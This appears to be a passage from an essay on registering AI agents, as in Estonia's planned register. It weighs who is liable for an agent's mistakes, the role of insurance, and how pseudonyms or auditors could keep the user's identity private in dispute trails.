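Vahtras argues for registering agents. She runs e-Residency, an Estonian state programme that gives foreigners a digital identity. According to Vahtras, the Estonian government began developing a register in June 2026. Members of her programme would be among its users. Under the current proposal, a person would receive a registered number that could be linked to one or more agents. Services would see that a machine had acted, and that person would be liable for what the agent did within its permissions.

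As with a separate agent certificate, Ana could withdraw the agent's authority without affecting her own identity card. The registration could also outlast any particular model. Estonia already has a familiar system for acting on someone else's behalf, and agents would be a new kind of representative in it. An accountant can file a client's taxes, for example, and an adult can manage an elderly parent's affairs in the health portal.

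The permissions could be fine-grained. The Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* mentions agents that may only view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or act within a financial limit. An agent that may prepare a booking but not confirm it would be close to the login-only agent discussed here, and the restriction would cover clicks as well as signatures.

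It is less clear who would be liable for mistakes. Emerging Europe's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* reports that Prime Minister Michal gave no start date and no detail on how the state would assign responsibility. Vahtras says more definitely that the natural person is liable. The painter would then know whom to hold liable, but Ana would be liable for faults she could neither see nor correct, unless she had a claim against the operator. Gizmodo's *Estonia is giving AI agents personal identification codes* calls the programme more of a tracking system than an answer to the question of accountability. This seems fair for now, though a law on accountability would be hard to apply without a way to track agents.

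Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, also proposes registration. He says the law needs to identify responsible actors, trace causes and establish who had authority, and that where money or serious risks are involved, there must also be funds to pay claims. A registration number doesn't provide those funds, but a register could require insurance, as many countries do for cars. Then the painter could recover his loss even if Ana had no savings and the operator had closed. Registration would do little about agents whose owners never register them, unless banks and large websites turned those agents away.

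### Keeping Ana's name sealed

Records that always trace an agent's acts to Ana also let other people track her. Flanagan worries most about identifiers that let different services connect one person's activities. An agent can reveal more than ordinary browsing does, because its instructions contain reasons and limits. For example, an airline might learn that a traveller has a medical condition, little money and a job interview they want to hide from their employer.

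Flanagan also points out that a service can often check an agent's authority without knowing who gave it. The painter who gets the job will learn Ana's address, but the twenty others who sent quotations don't need her name. The booking site could show them only that the agent has permission to ask for one.

Kühlewind and Birkholz list several ways to keep identities and content out of the shared trail while leaving a way back:

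| Method | What outsiders see | Who can reveal the original | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | A meaningless string | Whoever kept the original | The holder can delete it, and outsiders can guess short originals |
| Encryption to an auditor | Unreadable data | The auditor | The auditor can read it without waiting for a dispute |
| A different identifier for each service | A separate pseudonym at each site | Whoever holds the table of pseudonyms | Harder to follow one job across several sites |
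| An opaque number for everything behind the operator | One number | The operator's side | The operator may be a party to the dispute |

Hashing Ana's identity number would protect her very little. A Belgian National Register number has six digits for the date of birth, three for a serial number and two check digits calculated from the rest. That leaves roughly 36 million possible numbers per century, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes. Adding a random value before hashing, as AP2 requires for orders, prevents this, but somebody then has to keep that value safe until a dispute arises.

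Even a trail without names reveals some information. A shared trace number can show how many agents worked on a job and in what order. A hash registered in a transparency log shows when an interaction took place, but not what it was about.

For a consumer like Ana, a different pseudonym for each service seems the best starting point, because it stops the booking site and the paint shop from matching their records of her. Somebody other than the operator should hold the table that links the pseudonyms to her, and should open it only for a court or an agreed dispute body. To make secret look-ups harder, two organisations could each hold half of the key to the table. The table would have to be kept for as long as the painter can sue, which may be years after Ana has stopped using the agent.

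This protection puts the painter at a disadvantage, because he is unlikely to pay a lawyer to find out a name if he has lost €500 on a cancelled job. Small claims like his would need a cheap procedure at the booking site, or a deposit or insurance that pays him without anyone opening the table.
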